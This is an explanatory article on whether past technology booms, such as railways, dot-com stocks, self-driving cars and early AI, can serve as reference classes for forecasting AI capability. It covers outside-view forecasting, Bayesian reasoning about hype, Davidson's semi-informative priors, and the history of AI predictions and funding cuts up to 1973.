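# Past Technology Booms as Guides to Forecasting AI Capability

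## What a reference class is, and what is being forecast

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from earlier technology booms, periods when a new invention drew heavy investment and public excitement. They compare AI to the railways of the nineteenth century, the internet companies of the late 1990s or the self-driving cars of the 2010s, and expect it to follow a similar course. Psychologists and project planners have developed a vocabulary for this kind of reasoning, and a good deal is known about when it works.

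The commonest version of the argument is short:

1. Earlier technologies attracted a great deal of hype and then disappointed.
2. AI attracts a great deal of hype.
3. So AI will probably disappoint.

The columnist Michael Hiltzik reasons this way in *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, which groups self-driving cars, humanlike robots and AI chatbots as subjects of exaggerated promises. This is ordinary induction, and there is nothing wrong with its form, but "disappoint" can mean at least three things. A technology may fail to do what people said it would. It may work, but people and firms may take it up slowly. Or it may work and spread widely, but its investors may still lose their money.

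Writers easily slip from one of these meanings to another. McNamee (2026), in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, concludes that AI has fallen far short of its promise. McNamee, a former investor in Google and Facebook, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have an error rate that nobody can fix, which is a claim about what the technology can do. He also cites surveys in which companies report slow productivity gains, which is evidence about use, and asks where the business customers are that pay more for AI services than the services cost to supply, which is a question about money. Any one of these claims could be true while the other two were false. The economics writer Duncan Weldon separates them more carefully. Weldon (2026), in *Is the AI bubble about to go "pop"*, has no doubt that generative AI works, but worries that it will not earn enough, fast enough,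 to cover what companies are spending on it.

### The inside view and the outside view

Suppose a builder looks over a kitchen, prices the cabinets and labor, allows a little for surprises and quotes $30,000. The builder is taking the inside view, which means forecasting from the details and causes of the case at hand. The homeowner could instead take the outside view and forecast from how similar jobs turned out. The reference class is the set of past jobs the homeowner judges similar enough to forecast from. The base rate of an outcome, such as running over budget, is how often it occurred in that class.

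There is a rough base rate for renovation overruns. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly 80% of homeowners went over budget on their last renovation, and that 44% of those who did said they overspent by $5,000 or more. These figures compare spending with the owners' budgets, which may differ from the builders' quotes, so they are only a proxy for how often a builder exceeds the quote. Still, a homeowner who knows nothing else about the job should consider an overrun much more likely than not, even if the quote looks careful.

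The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named the inside and outside views with Amos Tversky, learned the difference from one of his own projects. *Beware the 'inside view'* describes how his team set out in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After a year of work, the team expected to need about two more. Kahneman then asked its curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he gave his own estimate, which was still in line with everyone else's. The book took eight more years, though Kahneman regards the close match with the other teams' times as a fluke. He claims only that the outside view, with a well-chosen class, gives a "baseline prediction", the forecast one would make knowing nothing about the case except its category. The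 forecaster then adjusts it for whatever is special about the case.

The forecast depends on how well the reference class is chosen. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman's idea into a working method for construction projects. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) says the class should be broad enough to yield meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, and concedes that such a class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies.

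A base rate also applies only to a particular outcome. In the figures that Fortune reported, nearly half of homeowners said they had liked the house more before the remodeling, while the base rate for going over budget on the same projects was nearly 80%. Neither rate can be used to predict whether the new oven will work. Similarly, a base rate for "disappointing" technologies is useful only if it specifies which kind of disappointment it counts.

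### Capability, adoption and investment return

Capability is what a technology can do when tested, regardless of who uses it or pays for it. It might mean speed and load for a locomotive, and it means performance on tasks for AI. One common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

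Adoption is how widely and how deeply people and firms use a technology. The two can differ. If every employee of a company opens a chatbot once a week but otherwise works as before, adoption there is wide but shallow.

Investment return is what a technology's investors gained or lost. It depends on the price they paid and on how much of the technology's value stays with the companies they own instead of passing to customers and competitors.

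The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws a similar line between capability and adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*. The paper borrows three stages from the study of how innovations spread: invention, which produces methods and capabilities; innovation, which turns them into products; and diffusion, in which people take up the products and adapt to them. A large language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses one is an innovation. The paper stresses the gap between the two, since a test of a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. Poor sales of a product are also weak evidence about the underlying model, because the product may be clumsy, expensive or badly suited to how its buyers work.

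The three outcomes affect one another. Weak capability limits adoption, and heavy losses can cut off funding for further research. But a forecaster who predicts that the technology will stop improving because investors will lose money has to argue for that link, since the analogy alone doesn't establish it.

### The internet in 1999

The internet at the end of 1999 shows how far apart the verdicts can be.

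In the late 1990s, the internet's capability was good and improving fast. *Growth in the "New Economy"* (Galbi, 2000), a paper by an economist at the US telecommunications regulator, cites an equipment maker's estimate that optical gear had become 100 times better for its price in a decade. It also describes a system, due to ship in volume in 2000, that could send 560 gigabits per second down a single fiber for 3,600 kilometers. In a *New Yorker* essay reposted by Machine Learning Times, the writer remembers the technology of those years as already "somewhat complete": connections would obviously get faster, and streaming, online shopping and cloud storage were already foreseeable uses, though the engineering still lay ahead. Someone who predicted in 1999 that the internet would be able to do these things was right.

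Americans went online much faster than they moved their shopping there. The number of Americans online rose from 57 million in 1998 to 95 million in 2000, according to Census Bureau counts in Internet News' *Computer, Net Access Standard for Many Americans*. Pew Research Center's *Internet use* puts the share of US adults online at 52% in 2000 and 96% in 2025. The US government's first estimate of online retail sales, reported by CBS News, was $5.3 billion for the last quarter of 1999, or 0.6% of the $821.2 billion in all retail sales. The share had reached 16.1% by the second quarter of 2020, according to the Census Bureau (2020), and 17.1% by the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Takes 17.1% of Retail Sales as Online Growth Accelerates* (2026). A forecaster could have been right that nearly everyone would go online and still been wrong to expect shops to vanish within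 a few years.

Investors who bet on the same technology got very different results depending on when they bought. The Nasdaq, a share index heavy with technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and had fallen nearly 77% by September 2002. Even then, it was about 18% above its close on August 9, 1995, the day the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. Goldfarb and Kirsch find in *Bubbles and Crashes* that the index did not regain its peak value, adjusted for inflation, until January 2018. Weldon gives 2015, without adjusting for inflation.

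The online toy seller eToys shows the difference between whether a technology works and how a company that uses it performs. Its website worked, and its own investors could buy toys there. But its revenue for all of 1999 was $30 million, which the store chain Toys “R” Us took in a single day. Its shares fell from $86 in February 2000 to nine cents shortly before it closed in March 2001. That fall was not evidence that websites could not sell toys.

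### Hype and bubbles

Hype means public or investor expectations that exceed what the evidence at the time supports. A strong technology can be hyped as easily as a weak one, and the expectations can still turn out to be right. Weldon thinks the internet eventually lived up to the predictions of its wildest promoters.

A famous false claim about internet traffic shows why capability can't be judged from hype. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, wrote that data traffic in 1999 was doubling every 90 days, which would mean nearly seventeenfold growth in a year. Galbi compared such claims with a careful study by Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T, which suggested that traffic on the internet's main links had roughly doubled each year in 1997 and 1998. Galbi traced the inflated figures to one network company, UUNET, which had reportedly counted the length of its lines as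 well as the data rate they carried. Anyone who said at the time that the claim was hugely exaggerated was right. But the claim was about traffic, so its failure gave no reason to doubt the optical equipment, which was improving very quickly in the same years.

A bubble is a rise in asset prices beyond what later earnings justify, followed by a large fall. It is hard to decide which prices were justified, because one can tell a story about a new technology that makes almost any price look reasonable. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore start with a "boom and bust episode", which is any substantial rise and later fall in prices. They keep "bubble" for episodes that also had an influx of novice investors and an identifiable story that drew them in, so they can classify an episode without testing the technology.

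Prices can collapse even when the technology delivers. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes a "profitability bust", in which the economic gains are real but investors don't capture enough of them as profit to recover their investment. This could happen to AI companies if their products became a standardized commodity, and firms that use AI might prosper as a result. EconoFact also describes "dashed expectations", in which a technology pays off in some sectors but does little for overall productivity or profits for years. Its examples are railways and the internet.

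Some critics of the AI industry separate its financial prospects from what its models can do. The blog post *What we're talking about when we talk about the AI bubble* (2026) predicts that the leading AI companies will run out of time to become profitable, and dismisses much of the talk about AI as close to magical thinking. It discusses the models' current abilities separately, and calls the models the biggest breakthrough yet in computer processing of human language.

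The best-known picture of hype is the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner uses to advise its clients. Gartner describes a technology as passing through five stages. At the Innovation Trigger, a possible breakthrough brings publicity, often before a usable product exists. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, some success stories circulate, often alongside scores of failures. In the Trough of Disillusionment, interest fades as trials fail to deliver, and some producers go out of business. On the Slope of Enlightenment, products improve and more firms see how to benefit from them. On the Plateau of Productivity, mainstream adoption takes off. According to the guide that accompanies Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024), the height of the curve represents expectations, the passage often takes three to five years, and some technologies drop out on the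 way. Whether real technologies follow this path is open to question, but even if they do, a technology's capability could keep rising while the technology sinks into the trough.

### The usual comparisons

Six episodes come up again and again when people argue about AI from history.

- Early AI research, from 1956 on: leading researchers expected machines with general human abilities within a few decades, and those decades passed without them.
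- Expert systems, programs that apply hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists: companies bought them eagerly in the 1980s and then lost interest.
- Railways: US companies borrowed heavily to lay track, and many went bankrupt around the financial panic of 1873, as EconoFact recounts, though the railways themselves went on to transform the economy.
- The dot-com years: share prices crashed, and the internet changed daily life anyway.
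- Self-driving cars: confident dates passed. Elon Musk predicted in 2015 that a fully autonomous Tesla would appear in 2018 and have regulators' approval by 2021, and Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) records that neither happened on time.
- Blockchain, a digital ledger that many computers keep in common: ACT Wiki's *Gartner Hype Cycle*, a page for corporate treasurers, lists it among technologies that seemed to have a compelling use and never reached the mainstream.

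Railways and the internet also appear in a more hopeful argument as general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions, as electricity did. The same two cases can support both arguments because the hopeful one concerns adoption over many decades and the gloomy one concerns the first investors' losses. Early AI and self-driving cars are cited mainly because capability arrived later than promised, and blockchain because few people found a use for it. Pooling all six as "overhyped technologies" combines different kinds of failure, and which of them resemble AI is a separate question.

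## How a base rate becomes a forecast, and why the choice of class matters

Builders have finished many kitchen renovations, so a homeowner can look up how often they go over budget. Nobody has yet built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, so a base rate for AGI has to come from some other kind of event. Forecasters disagree about which events to use and whether to use this method at all.

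### Why the method works for bridges and railways

The outside view does very well on ordinary, repeated tasks. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes two experiments that show this in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). In one, people who planned in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average, so the detailed planning made the forecasts worse. In the other experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, even though they said they had finished similar work one day before. They did not use this base rate in their forecasts, and they finished the essays one day before the deadline.

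A forecaster who starts from the class average still has to decide how far to adjust it. In a procedure that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, the size of the adjustment depends on how reliable estimates for particular cases have proved:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates of this kind and the actual results. If r is 0, the forecaster uses the class average, and if r is 1, the forecaster keeps their own estimate. Kahneman's textbook team estimated three years in total, and the class average was about 8.5 years. If r were 0.2 for estimates like the team's, the corrected forecast would be 7.4 years. That figure leaves out the teams that never finished.

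Flyvbjerg's method for construction projects, called reference class forecasting, has three steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the planned one.
2. Work out how the outcomes in that class varied, for example how far each project's final cost exceeded its estimate.
3. Decide where the planned project probably falls in that range, and adjust its estimate to match.

Suppose planners price a tram line at $100 million, and suppose half of comparable lines overran by 40% or less and 80% overran by 60% or less. A budget of $140 million then has a 50% chance of being enough, and $160 million has an 80% chance. The planners can make this forecast without knowing what would cause an overrun, whether old sewers, a bankrupt contractor or a new mayor.

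They can do this because many past lines are finished, a single number records how each turned out, and the new line resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble one another. Yudkowsky compares such a forecast to drawing one more ball from a barrel after many earlier draws. As early as 2005, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he reserved the term "outside view" for cases where a forecaster can look up what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing". He wrote that picking analogies to support a conclusion was a different activity.

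AGI meets none of these conditions. There are no finished cases, and people disagree about what would count as one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, that the field lacks resolved forecasts, meaning forecasts whose outcome is known. Without them, nobody can check whether events that a method gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

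### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which class one uses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons, an insurer could estimate the chance of reaching 80 from the records of 60-year-old women, of smokers or of marathon runners. The three estimates would differ even if all the records were sound.

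The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that this problem affects nearly every useful account of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He divides it into the metaphysical question of which probability is the true one and the epistemological question of which number to act on. The metaphysical question goes away if every probability is a probability given something, since the woman can have one chance of reaching 80 given that she smokes and another given that she runs. Hájek concedes that the epistemological question remains, since the insurer still has to quote her one price.

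A common rule, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Records of 60-year-old women who both smoke and run marathons would be best, if the insurer had enough of them. Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, shows that when the figures for the narrow class are too vague to use, one can often derive a precise estimate for it from precise figures for the broad one.

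The narrowest reference class for AI, large language models, contains only the case whose future is in question. Some broader classes have base rates that are of little use for predicting whether AI will succeed, because the rates follow from how people define the classes. Past attempts to build human-level AI have a success rate of zero, and the rate will stay at zero until one succeeds. Attempts at powered flight had the same record in 1902, the year before the first success. General-purpose technologies have all spread through the economy, because a technology must do so to count as general-purpose.

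### The dispute over outside views of AI

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for forecasting AI from the outside. In a 2008 essay that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson compared the arrival of advanced AI to earlier jumps in the rate of growth. Animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. Human numbers doubled every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers. After about 1730 the economy at first doubled in 58 years, and later in about 15. Hanson extrapolated to a next stage in which the economy would double every week or two. He also warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next jump as an exception, and reminded them that some people had thought the old rules did not apply to dot-com companies.

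This is a very small class, and its members have little in common. The first figure measures brains, the next two measure populations and the last measures output.

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that anyone who dislikes the result can choose another class. A blogger had grouped belief in an AI-driven transformation with other beliefs that a new world is coming, and gave their success rate as 0%. Yudkowsky would rather compare self-improving AI to the origin of life, which would imply a far larger change than Hanson expects. He calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Neither side can settle it until the event has happened, when the forecast is no longer needed.

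Hanson replied under the post that his case had never relied on a single extrapolation and that he had not tried to end the discussion. He sees a continuum from outside views, which use surface features "of widely known value", to inside views, which use longer chains of inference about hidden workings. He proposed that both sides examine how well their categories had served earlier forecasters, and asked Yudkowsky to do so for "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky preferred to remove the labels from the past events and ask how much one could still infer from them. He thought the invention of agriculture was weak evidence about AI by that test.

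By 2019 Hanson was also using a different class. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several. He likened the current boom to those of the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, when impressive demonstrations had also persuaded people that AI was close. He considered the Go-playing program AlphaGo a big step, but no bigger than some earlier ones in computing. He thought human-level AI was unlikely to arrive in one leap because innovation usually consists of many small advances, as in the steady improvement of the best locomotives. If human-level AI were 200 years away on average and could come at any moment, its chance of arriving in any given year would be 1 in 200. But if decades of work had brought the field only halfway, the chance of covering the other half in five years would be much smaller than that.

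Hanson's two forecasts are compatible, since one is about how fast the economy grows after the change and the other is about when the change comes. The 2019 forecast, however, depends on an inside-view judgment of roughly how far along the field is. Hanson took that judgment from experienced researchers, who he said agreed pretty uniformly that human-level AI was not close. That support has weakened, as Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of frontier AI laboratories now expect AGI within one to four years. They also cite a large survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task.

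Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, objects to the term "outside view" in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He had earlier urged people to use the outside view far more, but found that they had stretched the term to cover trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for bias and the feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The experiments that gave the outside view its good reputation did involve one, so a person who says "on the outside view, AGI is unlikely" may be making a hunch sound better supported than it is. Kokotajlo wants people to say which method they are using. He accepts reference classes, but asks for a large sample of closely similar cases and calls anything looser an analogy.

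Kokotajlo begins with a remark that, because nobody has seen an AGI takeoff, any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. He thinks this is exactly backwards, because the outside view would be much more useful if there had been many takeoffs.

One reviewer of the post replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes to give up those words. The reviewer said that remembering to take the outside view had often led to better judgments, and thought it would be enough to ask people what they meant by the term. Kokotajlo found this advice sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept "outside view" for arguments based on patterns and "inside view" for arguments based on mechanisms, without assuming that either kind was better.

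A poor outside view can also be the best forecast available. *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue, discusses someone who has seen many humans sleep for eight hours and now sees a sleeping cat. The human figures are weaker evidence about a cat than about another human, but an observer with no other evidence may still do best to use them. AI forecasters have other evidence because they can test the systems. *The Outside View isn't magic* recommends escaping reference class tennis by building a model with enough variables and enough data. It grants that some trends hold for decades without an agreed explanation, and cites Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip.

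### What hype tells a forecaster

The argument that AI will disappoint because it is hyped puts AI in the class of hyped technologies. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a forecaster can learn from this. Let C mean that the promised capability arrives by a stated date, and let H mean that the technology attracts heavy hype beforehand. Then

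P(C given H) = P(H given C) × P(C) / P(H)

and the same formula holds with "not C" in place of C. Dividing one by the other removes P(H) and leaves

P(C given H) / P(not C given H) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(H given C) / P(H given not C)]

The posterior odds are the odds that the capability arrives once the forecaster knows about the hype. They equal the prior odds multiplied by how common hype is among technologies that arrive, divided by how common it is among those that don't.

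The table uses invented numbers for 200 technologies, half of which delivered the promised capability. Hype surrounded 80% of the successes and 60% of the failures.

| | Capability arrived | Capability did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Hyped | 80 | 60 |
| Not hyped | 20 | 40 |

The prior odds are even and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, so the posterior odds are 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. Counting gives the same result, since 80 of the 140 hyped technologies arrived. If only 40% of the failures had attracted hype, the ratio would be 2 and the forecast would rise to 67%. If hype were equally common in both groups, the forecast would stay at 50%. Hype would lower the forecast only if it were more common among failures than successes, which could happen if promoters turned to publicity mainly when they had no results to show.

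Hype can be a good sign even if most hyped technologies fail. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 technologies succeed, and that hype surrounds 80% of the successes and 60% of the failures. That gives 80 hyped successes and 540 hyped failures, so 87% of hyped technologies fail. But of the 380 technologies that nobody hyped, 360 fail, which is 95%. Even if a critic accurately listed all 540 hyped failures, a forecaster should still be slightly more hopeful about a hyped technology than about one without hype.

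Such a list is useless on its own because it fills only one of the table's four cells. A forecaster also needs the hyped successes to calculate what share of hyped technologies fail, and the unhyped cases to tell whether hype makes any difference. Goldfarb and Kirsch include technologies without bubbles in their sample, but the outcome they study is share prices.

You On AI Encyclopedia's *Reference Class Forecasting* describes "this time is different" as the kind of argument that led to every previous AI winter, when funding for AI and interest in it collapsed. It would treat the claim as evidence of bias. But the claim is evidence of bias only if people make it less often when the time really is different, and supporters of technologies that succeeded presumably made it too.

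Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. If people are excited about an AI model because it passed a hard test, a forecaster who has already accounted for the result learns little from the excitement. The ratio should then compare hyped and unhyped technologies with similar test results, and it may be close to 1.

### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tries to estimate the chance of AGI without treating any past technology as a close match for it. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much work has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived. In the simplest version, each year is a trial that could have produced AGI but did not.

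Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any trials, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), as if the forecaster had started with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

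By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, and Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But someone who used the rule in 1956 would have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% if each trial lasts two years instead of one and rising to 99% if each lasts a month.

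Davidson keeps the one imaginary success and adds imaginary failures until the chance on the first trial is believable. If p is that first-trial probability, there are 1/p imaginary trials in all. After n real failures, the chance for the next trial is

1 / (1/p + n)

Davidson illustrates this with a traveler who has seen ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveler first thought the chance of rain on a given day was 1/2, the estimate drops to 1/12. If the first guess was 1/50, it drops only to 1/60, because dry days are less surprising to someone who already thought rain was unlikely.

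For AGI, Davidson's preferred p is 1/300. About 70 years have passed without AGI since 1956, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/370. The chance that the next ten years also pass without it is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 369/379. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6%.

In 1956 the same p would have given 10/309, or 3.2%, for the following ten years, so seven decades without AGI have lowered the forecast by only about half a percentage point. The choice of p matters much more, since the ten-year chance today is 5.6% if p is 1/100 and 0.9% if p is 1/1,000.

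Davidson chose p with the help of four reference classes, so the problem of choosing a class comes back here.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's rating of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
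| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. The class Davidson trusts most relies on 11 successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. Like a list of hyped failures, this list is biased because its cases were selected by outcome. Davidson recognizes this and sets his conservative estimate lower to allow for it. He calls all four arguments fairly weak.

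The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Counting by calendar year gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore tried treating each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. He assumed that this total grew by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for a typical field, so AI gets more than twice as many trials in the same period. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, made in 2021, rose from 4% to 8%.

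Davidson then counted each 1% increase in the compute (amount of computation) used to develop the largest AI system as a trial. Chips were getting cheaper and developers were spending more, so many trials would take place before 2036. With p at 1/300 and a mid-range assumption about how much compute matters compared with research, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7% if the most expensive training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. His central estimate for this method was 15%, partly because he gave weight to a much later starting date, on the theory that AGI was out of reach until computers could roughly match the brain. Combining the three ways of counting, and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

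A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to the method, argues that there is no clear "first trial" for AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson agrees that the trials are unrealistic but thinks the results depend mainly on the inputs. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the yearly chances of AGI in these models were within a factor of two of those in the simpler model, because the forecaster still did not know how many steps were left.

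Leaving out that information is the method's most serious limitation. After 70 years, with yearly trials and p at 1/300, the forecast for the next ten years is 2.6% whether the best programs can barely play checkers or can do 95% of the tasks in a typical office. Davidson says that the method excludes evidence of how close AGI is and how fast researchers are approaching it, and adds, "For some, this is the most important evidence we have." In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term estimates too high, because AI systems were then far less capable than AGI. As systems improve, the same omission can make the estimates too low.

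A forecaster can correct for this by using the 2.6% as a prior and applying Bayes' rule. If the progress so far were 20 times as likely when AGI is less than ten years away as when it is not, the forecast would rise to about 35%. The factor of 20 is an illustration, and a real figure would have to come from tests of the systems themselves.

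## Early AI optimism and expert systems, 1956–1993

AI has already had two booms, so its past is an obvious reference class for its future. The first boom began in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and faded in the early 1970s. The second came in the 1980s, when companies rushed to buy expert systems. Researchers promised different things in each boom, and the two failed in different ways, though people often tell them as a single story of broken promises.

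### What the founders predicted

Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many early AI predictions and read them in context for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some of the field's founders did expect human-level AI within a few decades.

Herbert Simon said in a 1957 talk that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline.

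The mathematician I. J. Good made unusually precise forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for machines that could tackle the hardest problems in science. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. He was not describing quite the same machine each time, but the wait he predicted was no shorter in 1970 than in 1959.

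Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961, at age 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before any machine had done so. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Part of this confidence came from chess. Many early researchers believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and that they could then apply the same principles elsewhere. Some also thought they would find out how people think within only a few years.

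Muehlhauser argues that other famous predictions look less extravagant in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage, he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

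The context may matter less than he thinks. Comparative advantage concerns what someone does best relative to their other skills, so a person can have one even if a machine does everything better. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to the secretary. Simon's remark about jobs was a claim about economics, and he had introduced his other remark as a claim about technology. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes a similar passage from 1960, in which Simon predicted that machines would be able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years". The usual reading of Simon's claim about capability is probably right, although he did not predict that everyone would be out of work.

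Another well-known quotation is much more doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied it at the time and later called the quotation "made up". The article was about Shakey, a robot in California, and one of its developers said the reporter described demonstrations he had never seen. The reporter also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and imagined Shakey exploring the moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find either man giving that range before 1977, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. Even so, the *Life* quotation may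 be the reporter's invention rather than a failed forecast by Minsky.

Simon and Minsky did not persuade everyone. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said that an IBM 704 computer with more memory could possibly match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, thought that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which many components shared each function. That description fits the neural networks behind present AI fairly well. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of AI methods that Muehlhauser considers largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

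Muehlhauser suspects that if he had studied the field for less than 15 hours in those years, mostly by talking to optimists, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce, though he admits this is easy to say in hindsight. Most early papers predicted no dates, so the surviving predictions overrepresent researchers who were confident enough to publish a date.

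### What the early programs could do

The optimists relied mainly on demonstrations. One of the most impressive was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for his 1971 thesis. A user could type questions and commands in English about a simulated table of colored blocks. SHRDLU could work out which block "it" referred to, point out when a question was ambiguous and explain its own earlier actions. Haigh explains in a later *Communications of the ACM* column, "How the AI Boom Went Bust", that Winograd had written a separate subroutine for each verb, which was feasible because so little could happen on the table. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted SHRDLU's famous dialogue, and that the program had never worked reliably even with blocks.

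Small worlds also hid how quickly the number of possible action sequences grows with their length. Many early programs searched through these sequences until they found one that reached a goal. With 30 options at each step, there are 900 sequences of two steps and about 590 trillion sequences of ten. A computer 900 times as fast can look only two steps further ahead in the same time. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. During the 1970s, they showed that many of their central problems belonged to classes for which no known method stayed fast as the problems grew.

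The first boom failed because the technology's capabilities were too limited. The programs worked as demonstrated, but their methods did not extend to ordinary language or ordinary rooms. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered that MIT's AI laboratory was growing explosively when he arrived in 1974. A few years later, he said, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that."

### The cuts of 1966 and 1973

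Machine translation was the first field to lose its funding. The US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a scientific committee, known as ALPAC and led by Pierce, the skeptic from Bell Labs, to review progress. In 1966 the committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The government then canceled all its funding for these projects, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. The committee was right about the capability of the time. Its finding covered only the near future, so the good translation programs of later decades do not contradict it.

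Britain's Science Research Council commissioned a review of AI from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and computer studies of the brain, but opposed funding a separate science of machine intelligence to unite them. After his report appeared in 1973, the government continued to support AI research at only two universities. Haigh writes that the council had ordered the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory at Edinburgh. That makes the cut weak evidence of how well the research was going, even if many of Lighthill's criticisms were sound.

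American AI depended on the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. One grant, to MIT in 1963, was worth $2.2 million, according to Techopedia. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research without a direct military use. Legislators worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, and the restriction applied to other sciences too. Here again, funding fell partly for reasons that had little to do with what AI programs could do.

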